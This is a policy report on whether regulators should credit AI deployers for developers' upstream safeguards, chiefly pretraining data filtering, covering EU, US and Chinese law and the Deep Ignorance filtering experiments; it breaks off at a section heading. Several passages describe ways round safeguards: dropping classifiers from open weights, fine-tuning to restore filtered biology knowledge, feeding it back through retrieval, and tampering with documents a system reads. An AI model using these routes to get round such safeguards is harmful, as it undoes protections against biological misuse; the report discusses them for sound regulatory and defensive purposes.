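# How regulators should credit upstream safeguards, such as pretraining data filtering, in deployed AI

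## Upstream safeguards and what it means to credit them

Most companies that offer an artificial intelligence (AI) product did not train the model inside it. They adapted another organisation's general-purpose model, a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text or other data and can do many kinds of task. The organisation that trains the model is the developer, and the one that uses it or offers a product built on it is the deployer (EU law defines "deployer" more narrowly). Some developers take steps before or during training to make a model less dangerous, and these steps are called upstream safeguards. One example is pretraining data filtering, in which the developer removes material such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens from the data it first trains the model on.

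If a developer has kept dangerous biology out of a model, a deployer may ask a regulator why it should still pay for biology tests of its own product. Credit is any reduction in a deployer's duties, or in the risk that a regulator assigns to its product, because of an upstream safeguard. It appeals to regulators because one measure at the source could serve many products. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models, for example, grew from about 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023 (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*). The danger is that a regulator relaxes protections in a deployer's product because of something the developer did, perhaps long before, to a model that the deployer has since changed.

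### How a model reaches a deployer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the scientific evidence by Bengio and colleagues, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data, and data filtering happens at this stage. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training refines, largely through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). At the integration stage, someone combines the model with other parts, such as a chat window, web access and content filters, to make a usable product. Release and monitoring follow.

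Different firms can take charge at different stages. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor. One organisation trains the language model, another fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the patient data for the fine-tuning, so at least four organisations have shaped what the doctor sees on the screen. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the participants into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators (who embed a model in a finished system) and deployers, and notes that one company may hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that a company may supply some firms and be a customer of others.

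What the deployer can see and change depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. With a hosted service, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and the deployer sends it questions over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the parameters, which are the numbers set by training. Hosted fine-tuning falls between the two. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it as a form of co-creation in which the provider supplies the base model and computing power, and the downstream firm brings data and expertise from its own field.

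| Route | What the deployer receives | What the deployer can change | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The model's answers | Instructions, tools, documents for the model to read, filters of its own | The weights, sight of how customers use the model, the power to close accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers from a customised model | All of the above, and the examples used in fine-tuning | The weights, and a say over which modifications to allow |
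| Open weights | The parameters themselves | Everything in the model and around it | No sight of later use and no means of recall |

None of these routes normally gives the deployer the training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even the developers of open-weight models mostly publish neither the datasets nor the training pipeline, and for that reason prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source". A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot undo the release.

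### Safeguards before and after the hand-over

Upstream safeguards work alongside measures that act on the finished model or the product around it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers of the most advanced models, describes the main measures of this kind. Classifiers are separate programs that screen user inputs and model outputs and block material that looks dangerous. Access limits restrict who can use the model and which functions they can reach, for instance by checking identities or releasing a new model to a small group first. Monitoring looks for patterns over time, such as one account repeatedly raising the same forbidden subject. A deployer can run all of these itself, switch them on and off, and show a regulator the logs.

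Refusal training is harder to classify as upstream or downstream. It teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually through examples and human ratings of its answers. It is often listed among later-stage measures because it comes after pretraining and anyone able to fine-tune the model can add to it. Yet the developer normally does it, and, like data filtering, it changes the model's weights. Filtering is meant to limit what the model learns, whereas refusal training is meant to change how it responds and may leave the underlying knowledge intact. A regulator told only that a model "does not answer" questions about pathogens cannot know which measure is responsible.

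Filtering is also the less established practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs as measures that every member firm named in its safety framework. Only some of the frameworks included data filtering.

Closed models carry added safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international scientific exchange, developers cannot effectively protect open-weight models in the same way. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the classifier out. Tse and colleagues conclude that much of the burden moves back to the training stage. That argument applies to the model as released to everyone, but not to a company that builds a product on an open-weight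 model and runs it on its own servers, because that company can still put classifiers, access limits and monitoring around its product. If the company asks to drop these safeguards because the developer filtered the data, the regulator can refuse, since the company is able to keep them.

### Why deployers cannot repeat or easily inspect the developer's work

Deployers can afford to fine-tune a model but not to apply their own pretraining filter, because that would mean pretraining the model again on the filtered data. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which did not try to match the best models of similar size, trained each of its models on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original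 training, according to earlier work that Williams and colleagues cite.

Inspecting the weights poses a different difficulty, since they are a very long list of numbers with no record of which documents the developer left out. Hopkins and colleagues compare the components of most supply chains to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, and those of AI to the ingredients of a blended soup. In their formal version of the point, each component is the result of an operation on the components before it. More than one set of upstream operations can lead to a final model with the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not reveal the history. A model that answers biology questions badly may have had its training data carefully filtered, or it may just be small or poorly trained.

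The cleanest way to separate these explanations is to compare the filtered model with one that is as similar as possible but was trained without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues trained such a model for their experiments. A deployer cannot train one because of the costs just described, so it depends on the developer to have done so.

Customers of a hosted service may also not know what the "model" they are using consists of. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a vendor's model is a single trained object or a subsystem with several parts, some of them written by hand. If a hosted model refuses a question about toxins, the refusal could come from a keyword list in front of the model, which the vendor could remove overnight.

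The developer's information is also incomplete. Williams and colleagues think developers are unlikely to be able to predict or address the risks of every modification others might make. For a complete account, a regulator has to collect evidence from the developer about what it removed and from the deployer about what it added.

### Five forms of credit

Credit can take at least five forms. They differ in what the public loses if the safeguard proves weaker than the regulator believed.

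With *fewer tests*, the regulator lets the deployer skip or shorten evaluations that the developer's work seems to make redundant. The deployer of a filtered model might submit the developer's biology results in place of its own. Teichmann reads the EU AI Act as treating documentation similarly, so that a firm that fine-tunes another's model should document its changes and rely on the original documentation for the rest. If this credit is a mistake, the regulator loses information because nobody looks where the failure would show.

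*Fewer downstream controls* means that the deployer may run its product with fewer protections, for example without a classifier for biology questions or identity checks on new users. The Frontier Model Forum suggests something similar when it says that models with stronger behavioural alignment "might need fewer access restrictions". But it was describing how developers balance their own layers of defence, and by alignment it meant training in how to behave, including refusals, rather than data filtering. Granting this credit by mistake removes a working protection from a live product.

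Some regulators sort products into risk classes and attach heavier duties to the higher ones. They could credit a safeguard by moving a product to a lower class. An assistant for laboratory staff, for example, might drop from a class that requires an outside audit to one that requires only a self-assessment. No close precedent exists for a filter, but Tse and colleagues propose something similar for open-weight releases, with a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for suspension. A model qualifies for the green zone only if its residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are counted, is acceptable both for the model as published and for versions that others might fine-tune with bad intent. The zones govern a developer's decision to publish. If a regulator adapted them for deployers, moving a product to a lower-risk zone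 would ease a whole set of duties at once.

Under *a presumption of compliance*, the regulator treats a duty as fulfilled unless evidence shows otherwise. Suppose a rule requires reasonable measures against biological misuse, and using a model with a certified filter counts as such a measure. The deployer then has nothing more to prove, and it is up to the regulator to find a fault. A similar arrangement already exists for model providers. The European Commission (2025) tells providers of the most advanced general-purpose models that they can rely on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice to comply with the corresponding duties in the AI Act, but it offers deployers no such assurance.

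The last form, *mitigation in penalties or liability*, applies only after something has gone wrong. The deployer keeps all its duties, including every test and control, but an authority reduces its fine, or a court reduces the damages it owes, because it chose a model with a documented safeguard and had good reason to trust it. For example, a company whose chatbot gave out hazardous instructions might pay half the usual fine. A deployer that counts on leniency may take less care over its tests and controls.

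### Three claims behind a request for credit

A deployer seeking credit may say that its model "has a biology filter". The phrase can stand for three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the developer applied the filter. The evidence for this is records of what the filter targeted, which datasets it ran on, and what it removed.

Another claim is that the model lacks knowledge of the target domain, meaning the knowledge a filter is meant to keep out. A developer may run a filter exactly as described and still let some of that knowledge in, because filters miss documents. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a model can arrive at a dangerous capability by combining pieces of seemingly harmless material, so even finding every harmful document would not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

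The claim that matters most to the public is that the deployed system is safer. That system includes the model and its fine-tuning, tools, instructions, other safeguards and users, and the natural comparison is with the same product built on an unfiltered model. Tse and colleagues point out that filtering limits what a model knows but does not stop it from using dangerous information that someone feeds in, for instance through retrieval, which means giving the model documents or search results to read while it answers. A product built on an unfiltered model can also be acceptably safe if strong controls surround it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise distinguishes a model's underlying capabilities from those that reach the end user, and raises the possibility of offering a filtered version to the general public and a fully capable one to trusted users.

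Image and video generators show that the difference between these claims matters in practice. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) examines how developers' choices affect the use of such models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Across three generations of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, filtering sexual material out of the training data was associated with less use of the model for sexual content. This is encouraging, but it is only a correlation. In another case, the developer also filtered its data, yet the model was popular for sexual content, and the paper judges that the filter was not a strong safeguard. A regulator that asked only whether the developer had filtered its data would have gotten the same answer in both cases. The paper also finds that much of the misuse comes from fine-tuned descendants of open-weight models rather than from the originals.

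### An invented case: one model, three deployers

Suppose a developer trains a language model and publishes its weights, which three companies download. Before pretraining, the developer removed documents that could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Its documentation describes this filter in two pages, but the developer does not publish the training data.

Deployer A runs a customer chatbot for a chain of furniture shops. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives the model written instructions for handling orders, deliveries and returns. The chatbot has no tools, so it cannot search the web or open documents. Anyone who visits the chain's website can type into it.

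Deployer B sells a research assistant to laboratories. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but its product searches a large collection of scientific papers and gives the model the relevant passages to answer from. The developer never screened those papers. Deployer B chose the collection and can see which papers the assistant retrieves.

Deployer C makes software for hospitals. It fine-tunes the model on its own clinical texts, including discharge letters and treatment guidelines, and publishes the new weights for others to download. It knows what its own texts contain but not which documents the developer removed from the original data. Publishing the weights also makes Deployer C a supplier. Hospitals and software firms that have never dealt with the original developer will build on its version, and Deployer C will not be able to see what they do with it.

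All three companies apply to the same regulator for credit. Each attaches, as its evidence, the developer's two pages on the filter.

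## What current law says about safeguards applied before release

Before the regulator in the invented case weighs the same two pages of evidence for each of its three applications, it needs a legal duty on the deployer and the power to ease that duty because of something the developer did. That duty is often missing, because in late 2026 most rules on the dangerous capabilities of AI bind the developer of the model. For example, if no law requires a deployer to run a biology test, there is no requirement to waive when the developer has filtered the training data.

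None of the main AI laws in the EU, the United States or China gives deployers a general right to credit for pretraining data filtering. The closest EU provision is a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, because filtered training data can help a product comply. In China, an application built directly on an officially filed model can go through a less demanding approval process.

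### Providers and deployers in EU law

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between "providers" and "deployers". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act after its July 2026 revision, gives both definitions. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface.

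Under these definitions, all three companies in the invented case are probably providers. Deployer B sells its research assistant under its own name, and the laboratories that buy it are the deployers in the EU sense. The same is true of Deployer C and its hospitals. Deployer A, which built its chatbot from downloaded weights for its own shops, is probably both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The original developer is the provider of the model.

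According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's position is that the upstream provider keeps the duties for the model, unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, and the downstream firm takes on the duties for the system. The heaviest system duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as recruitment, and certain safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices.

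A furniture chatbot falls into neither group, and a tool for searching scientific papers probably does not either. Deployer A must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but a biology filter does not affect that duty. The Act places almost no duties on A and B that credit for upstream safeguards could reduce. Deployer C has high-risk duties if its software is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

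### What the developer must pass on

The provider of a general-purpose model must document it for "downstream providers", the Act's term for firms that build the model into their own systems. The voluntary Code of Practice includes a standard form for this documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers the training method, the reasons for design choices, and the source, type, scope, volume and curation of the datasets. A pretraining data filter would appear under curation. Signatories promise to send downstream providers the documentation and any necessary clarification within 14 days, unless there is a legitimate reason for delay.

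This entitles a deployer to a description of the filter. The overview's categories do not include a measurement of how much the filter changed the model, and the form does not come with the training data.

Even the description may be unavailable in the invented case, because the Code's documentation commitments do not cover free and open-source models unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act uses that term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the same exemption in the Act itself. If the developer released the model's weights under a qualifying licence and the model is below the systemic-risk level, the developer must still publish a summary of the training content and keep a copyright policy. It does not have to give A, B and C any further account of the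 filter, so they may get nothing beyond the two pages.

Kyrychenko and colleagues also do not count a firm as a "downstream provider" if it only puts an interface on an unmodified model. Deployer A added only written instructions, so it is close to being such a firm. On their reading, it might have no claim to the documentation even if the model were closed.

### When changing a model makes a firm its provider

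Deployer C altered the weights and published the result, so it may have become the provider of a new model and taken on a provider's duties. The European Commission's guidelines, as described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, treat a modifier as the provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines assume such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the figure and describes such cases as exceptional.

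A modifier may not know how much computing power the developer used and may be unable to estimate it. In that case, Freshfields explains, a fixed number replaces the original figure: a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for others. (A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step.)

Suppose the developer used 3 × 10^24 operations to train the model, and the model does not pose systemic risk. Deployer C would become a provider if its fine-tuning used more than 10^24. Fine-tuning usually takes under 1% of the original training compute, so C would use less than 3 × 10^22 and stay far below the threshold. But if C could not find out or estimate the original figure, its threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22, roughly thirty times lower, and C could be only just under it. A developer that does not disclose its training compute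 can therefore affect its customers' legal status.

Neither threshold is designed to detect damage to a safeguard. Deployer C could use the same computing power to train on discharge letters or on virology papers, but only the virology papers would be likely to restore much of what a biology filter removed. If, as Freshfields' wording suggests, computing power is only a reason to assume a significant change, an authority could still find that a small modification had changed the model's capabilities. The Commission's FAQ gives less support to that argument, because under it modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one-third. Unless an authority or court takes the broader view, a firm that undoes a filter with little computing power will probably not acquire a model provider's duties by doing so.

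According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), when a modifier crosses the threshold, its documentation, training-data summary and copyright policy need to cover only the computing power and data it added. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission, so the reduction in duties is smallest for the models whose biological capabilities matter most.

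### Where EU law presumes compliance

The strongest form of credit in the Act is the presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write a technical standard at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers of high-risk systems can use this presumption in their conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements.

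A future standard could list the use of a suitably filtered model as one way to meet a requirement, which would give Deployer C something definite to rely on. But the standards are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that revised the Act, cites the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that these dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Without a standard that covers filtering, Deployer C can mention the developer's filter in its own risk file but must still show that its hospital product complies.

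Two other EU provisions give credit for work done under a different law. If a high-risk system meets the requirements of the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, authorities also treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the manufacturer's formal declaration covers them. The 2026 revision allows the Commission to limit certain AI Act duties for high-risk products where other product legislation gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the products, duties and conditions, and the overall level of protection must not fall.

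Both provisions give credit toward a named duty, and only if another law already protects the same interest. Legislators could write a similar rule for upstream safeguards. Neither provision covers these safeguards now, because a developer's filter is a technical measure and not a set of legal requirements.

Under the Act, an assessment also stops being sufficient after a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a hospital retrained Deployer C's product in such a way, the earlier assessment would no longer be enough.

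An authority could also credit upstream safeguards when it sets a fine. The Act directs authorities to consider the technical and organisational measures that the offending firm itself implemented, along with any other aggravating or mitigating factors. The developer's filter is not the deployer's own measure, but the deployer could argue that choosing a filtered model was a mitigating factor. The Act does not oblige the authority to agree.

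### Filtering in the Code of Practice

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only providers of models with systemic risk. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that Measure 5.1 requires those providers to put safety mitigations in place, and that its examples include filtering and cleaning training data. The Code's other examples include monitoring, refusal training, phased access and safeguards for downstream tools.

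Under the Code, a provider that uses a filter must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its mitigations, including the chance that someone will get around them. It must repeat the assessment if the way other systems incorporate the model has changed substantially or is about to. A developer that justified its release by pointing to a biology filter could not ignore the arrival of many products like Deployer B's, which supply the model with scientific papers.

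Signing the Code gives a provider a weaker legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. The European Union notes in the 2026 regulation that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", but model providers may rely on a code that has passed an official adequacy assessment.

Another part of the Code comes closer to giving credit. If a developer's model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than another model, the developer need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, and it has a lighter duty to give independent evaluators free access to the model. The test compares models and doesn't require any particular method, so a filtered model could qualify only if it were no more dangerous than its reference model. The benefit again goes to the developer. Deployer B could not use it to show that its research assistant is as safe as the bare model, because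 the assistant has a library attached.

### The EU bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material

The 2026 revision added two practices to the Act's prohibitions. One concerns AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video, audio or similar material of identifiable people without their consent. The other concerns systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that both have applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

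For providers, the bans depend partly on preventive measures. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes two situations in which a provider may not put a system on the market. The first is when the system's purpose is to produce the prohibited material. The second is when the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make that material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

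A recital in the regulation's explanatory preamble gives data cleaning, refusal training, controls on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions and abuse detection as examples of such safeguards. The measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of the material. This is the clearest recognition of training-stage safeguards in binding EU law, although the examples appear in the preamble and not in the article itself.

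A company might sell a photo-editing app built on an open-weight image model whose developer filtered sexual images out of the training data. That filtering might leave the app unable to produce intimate images reliably, in which case the foreseeable-result rule would not apply. If the app could still produce them, the filtering might count among its safeguards. Either way, the company has to show how its own app behaves, and the developer's filtering would help little if the company had fine-tuned the model on nude photographs.

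The duty to correct misuse is harder to meet with a data filter, because a developer cannot remove more images from a model that people have already downloaded. If users find a way around the filter, the app company needs a safeguard it can still change, such as an output classifier or a process for closing accounts. The European Union requires only corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, taking into account how the provider released it, including as open source. The prohibitions still apply to open-source systems.

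A firm that only uses such an app has much less need of credit, because the bans prohibit only use intended to generate or alter the forbidden material. A newspaper that retouches ordinary photographs with a poorly protected app does not break the bans, even if the app produces forbidden material by accident and the provider should have built better safeguards. A filter therefore benefits the provider, which in EU law includes most companies that sell products built on someone else's model.

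It is not yet clear how much weight authorities will give to data cleaning. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. William Fry thinks a provider that relied on contractual terms alone would struggle to show adequate safeguards. The demand for demonstrable results in each case suggests that a provider relying only on a developer's statement about its data would have similar trouble. The bans concern sexual material, so they do not help the three companies with their biology filter.

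### State law and the White House accord in the United States

American states introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to a count cited in *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The measures most relevant to dangerous capabilities apply to the companies that train the largest models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and how they apply mitigations. The law neither names nor excludes data filtering, so a developer may describe a filter as one of its mitigations. Deployers benefit only from being able to read the published information. A company that adapts someone else's model with far less computing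 power does not need a safety framework under SB 53, and the law has no provision for crediting that company for upstream safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). It similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, leaves the choice of training-stage measures to the developer, and gives deployers no credit for those measures. A deployer could get credit under Illinois's SB 315 only if the law both imposes a duty on deployers and eases that duty because of the developer's work.

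Two California bills deal with outside bodies that might check safeguards. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage, which resembles the liability form of credit. Because applications could also be certified, companies like Deployer B might have sought certification. However, using a filter would not have earned this protection without a certificate. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but offered no credit to the companies they audit.

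Other American laws deal with different harms. Colorado's AI Act, as Curl and Rozenshtein described it in March 2026, requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. The state had delayed it until at least June 2026. Reasonable care might include removing biased material from training data, but the Act does not concern help with pathogens. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images after someone notifies them, regardless of any filter in the model that produced the images.

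In the United States, someone harmed by a chatbot could sue its deployer for negligence, and the deployer could argue that choosing a filtered model was part of taking reasonable care. A court might accept that argument, but the deployer could not rely on it in advance as a provider can rely on a statutory presumption.

At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty that a regulator could relax, and it offers nothing to deployers that did not sign.

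### China's rules on training data

In China, the main duty falls on the company that offers a generative AI service to the public, even if another company trained the model. The government's 2023 Interim Measures make that company responsible for ensuring that the training data is lawful, so many deployers are accountable for data they have never seen.

Two Chinese national standards, both in effect since 1 November 2025, add detail. Both are recommended rather than compulsory, as their GB/T prefix indicates. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) has separate chapters on pretraining and fine-tuning data, and the pretraining chapter covers collection, preprocessing and use. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 implements data security specifications for generative artificial intelligence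 pre-training standard* summarises the main requirement as filtering out samples that the company has identified as risky. (TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards.) The other standard sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. Its 2024 draft required service providers to filter data, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

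"Risk" in these standards means something different from "dangerous capability" in the EU's Code. The 2024 draft of the training-data standard, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, extends to political censorship. A company could follow such a standard by removing criticism of the government and still leave detailed pathogen research in its data, so regulators elsewhere should not accept compliance as evidence that the company has filtered out hazardous biology.

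Chinese practice nonetheless comes closest to crediting deployers for upstream safeguards. Public services that could influence opinion must normally pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In January 2025, the regulator described a separate route in which applications that directly call a model already on file register with a local office. The deployer gets a simpler procedure because the model, including its training data, has already been reviewed.

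If the developer in the hypothetical case had filed its model in China, Deployers A and B could probably use this route, even though nobody had reviewed B's library of papers. Deployer C probably could not, because it no longer uses the model as filed.

The newest Chinese document is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September. It is guidance and creates no penalties. It calls for distinct responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users, and contains separate guidelines for developing models and building applications. It lists unsuitable training data and missing records of where data came from as AI risks.

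The framework also gives reasons for caution about relying on the developer. It warns that others can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms in open models, and that nobody can repair every copy at once. In closed models, outsiders struggle to audit the mechanisms. It adds that attackers can tamper with the documents and web pages a system reads after release, a danger that applies directly to Deployer B.

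The framework grades risk by factors such as the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. A filter could receive credit by lowering a system's grade, but the framework's grading principle does not name upstream safeguards as a factor.

### The regimes compared

"Deployer" in the table has its wide meaning, so it includes companies that EU law calls providers of AI systems.

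| Regime | Who bears the duty | Treatment of upstream measures | Credit for a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models | The model's provider, or a firm that modifies the model heavily | The Code lists data filtering as an example of a mitigation for models with systemic risk | None for the safeguard; a heavy modifier documents only its own changes, but takes on full systemic-risk duties where they apply |
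| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 and August 2028) | Mainly the system's provider | No specific rule on a model developer's filter | Possible through a future harmonised standard |
| EU bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material | The system's provider; users only if they seek the material | Data cleaning can count as a safeguard if the result is adequate in the specific system | Can help keep a product legal; no presumption |
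| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Developers describe their mitigations; filtering not named | None; silent on deployers' reliance |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of the most capable models | Left to the developer's safety framework | None |
| California SB 813, as first proposed | Certification optional for developers of models and applications | No specific credit for filtering | Would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits |
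| California AB 1405, as first proposed | AI auditors | None | None |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies, voluntarily | Internal controls and outside audit; no legal rule on filtering | None |
| China, training-data and service standards, with filing | Mainly the company offering the public service | Filtering of risky samples, with a broad and partly political idea of risk | Simpler registration for direct use of a filed model |
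| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Developers, service providers and users, as guidance | Unsuitable training data counts as a risk; warns that others can remove open models' safeguards | None stated |

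## What data filtering removes and how long the effect lasts

The EU texts that accept data filtering or cleaning as a safeguard give no figure for its effect. A regulator deciding on credit needs to know how much knowledge of the target domain a filter keeps out of a model, and how much work it takes to restore it. For text models, the most detailed public evidence comes from the experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 paper by researchers at EleutherAI (an open research group), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford.

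### How a filtering pipeline works

The researchers wanted a model that lacked knowledge useful for biological weapons but was otherwise normal. They took their definition of that knowledge from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that subject experts wrote about biology close to weapons work but harmless in itself. The questions come with a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. The experiments therefore tested only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

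The pipeline starts with a blocklist. The researchers gave another language model about 15,000 of the papers and asked it to pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, and then to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A simple program then searched all 410 million documents in the main training set for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data. The remaining 8.42%, about 35 million documents, were treated as suspect.

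The blocklist flags too much by design. On labelled test documents it found 98% of those in the target domain, but around half of everything it flagged was harmless. A hospital's page about vaccines, for example, could easily contain two of the terms. To keep such pages, the researchers trained a classifier, a much smaller language model that sorts text by its meaning, on about 198,000 labelled documents. They ran it only on documents the blocklist had flagged. They still preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text, so they set the classifier to reject anything that scored above roughly 1 in 100.

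One of several versions, the "strong filter", removed every document that the blocklist flagged, without using a classifier. That was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more science and question-answering material. Another version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of the documents there.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Filtering leaves less text, so the filtered models trained on some documents more than once to reach the same total as the unfiltered comparison model. Otherwise, a poor biology score might only have reflected less training.

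Running both the blocklist and the classifier over all the data took 0.83% as much computing as training a model, and the blocklist alone took less. A $476,000 computing contract covered the project's pretraining runs. A developer that finds a hole in its filter after training can fix the filter at little cost, but it has to pay to train the model again for the fix to take effect.

### What the filtered models lost

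The researchers used the WMDP-Bio questions in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model gets all four answers and picks one. In the other version, the model never gets the answers together, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each one separately. Random guessing scores 25% on both. The general-ability row averages scores on four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

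| Test | No filter | Blocklist only, throughout | Blocklist and classifier, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Proxy biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| General ability, average | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they stayed about ten points above chance, so the filter removed a little over 40% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. General ability hardly changed, with the blocklist-only model losing about half a point on average and the version with the classifier gaining a little.

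Some of the remaining multiple-choice score may come from test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original question set, and three other language models got between 50% and 55% right when shown only the answers. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, and the multiple-choice scores in the table come from the remaining 868. The other biology row uses 1,076 questions from the original set, leaving out only the 197 that did not suit its format. The researchers also tested whether the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. Extra practice on such questions raised the scores of the filtered and the unfiltered model by about two points each, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

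These models are modest, though. They were trained on English web text, cannot process images, and have had no training as chat assistants. The unfiltered model scored barely above 50% on the original test, so there was not much for a filter to remove. A filter that reduces this model to guessing may leave more knowledge in a stronger one.

### Filtered models can use what they read

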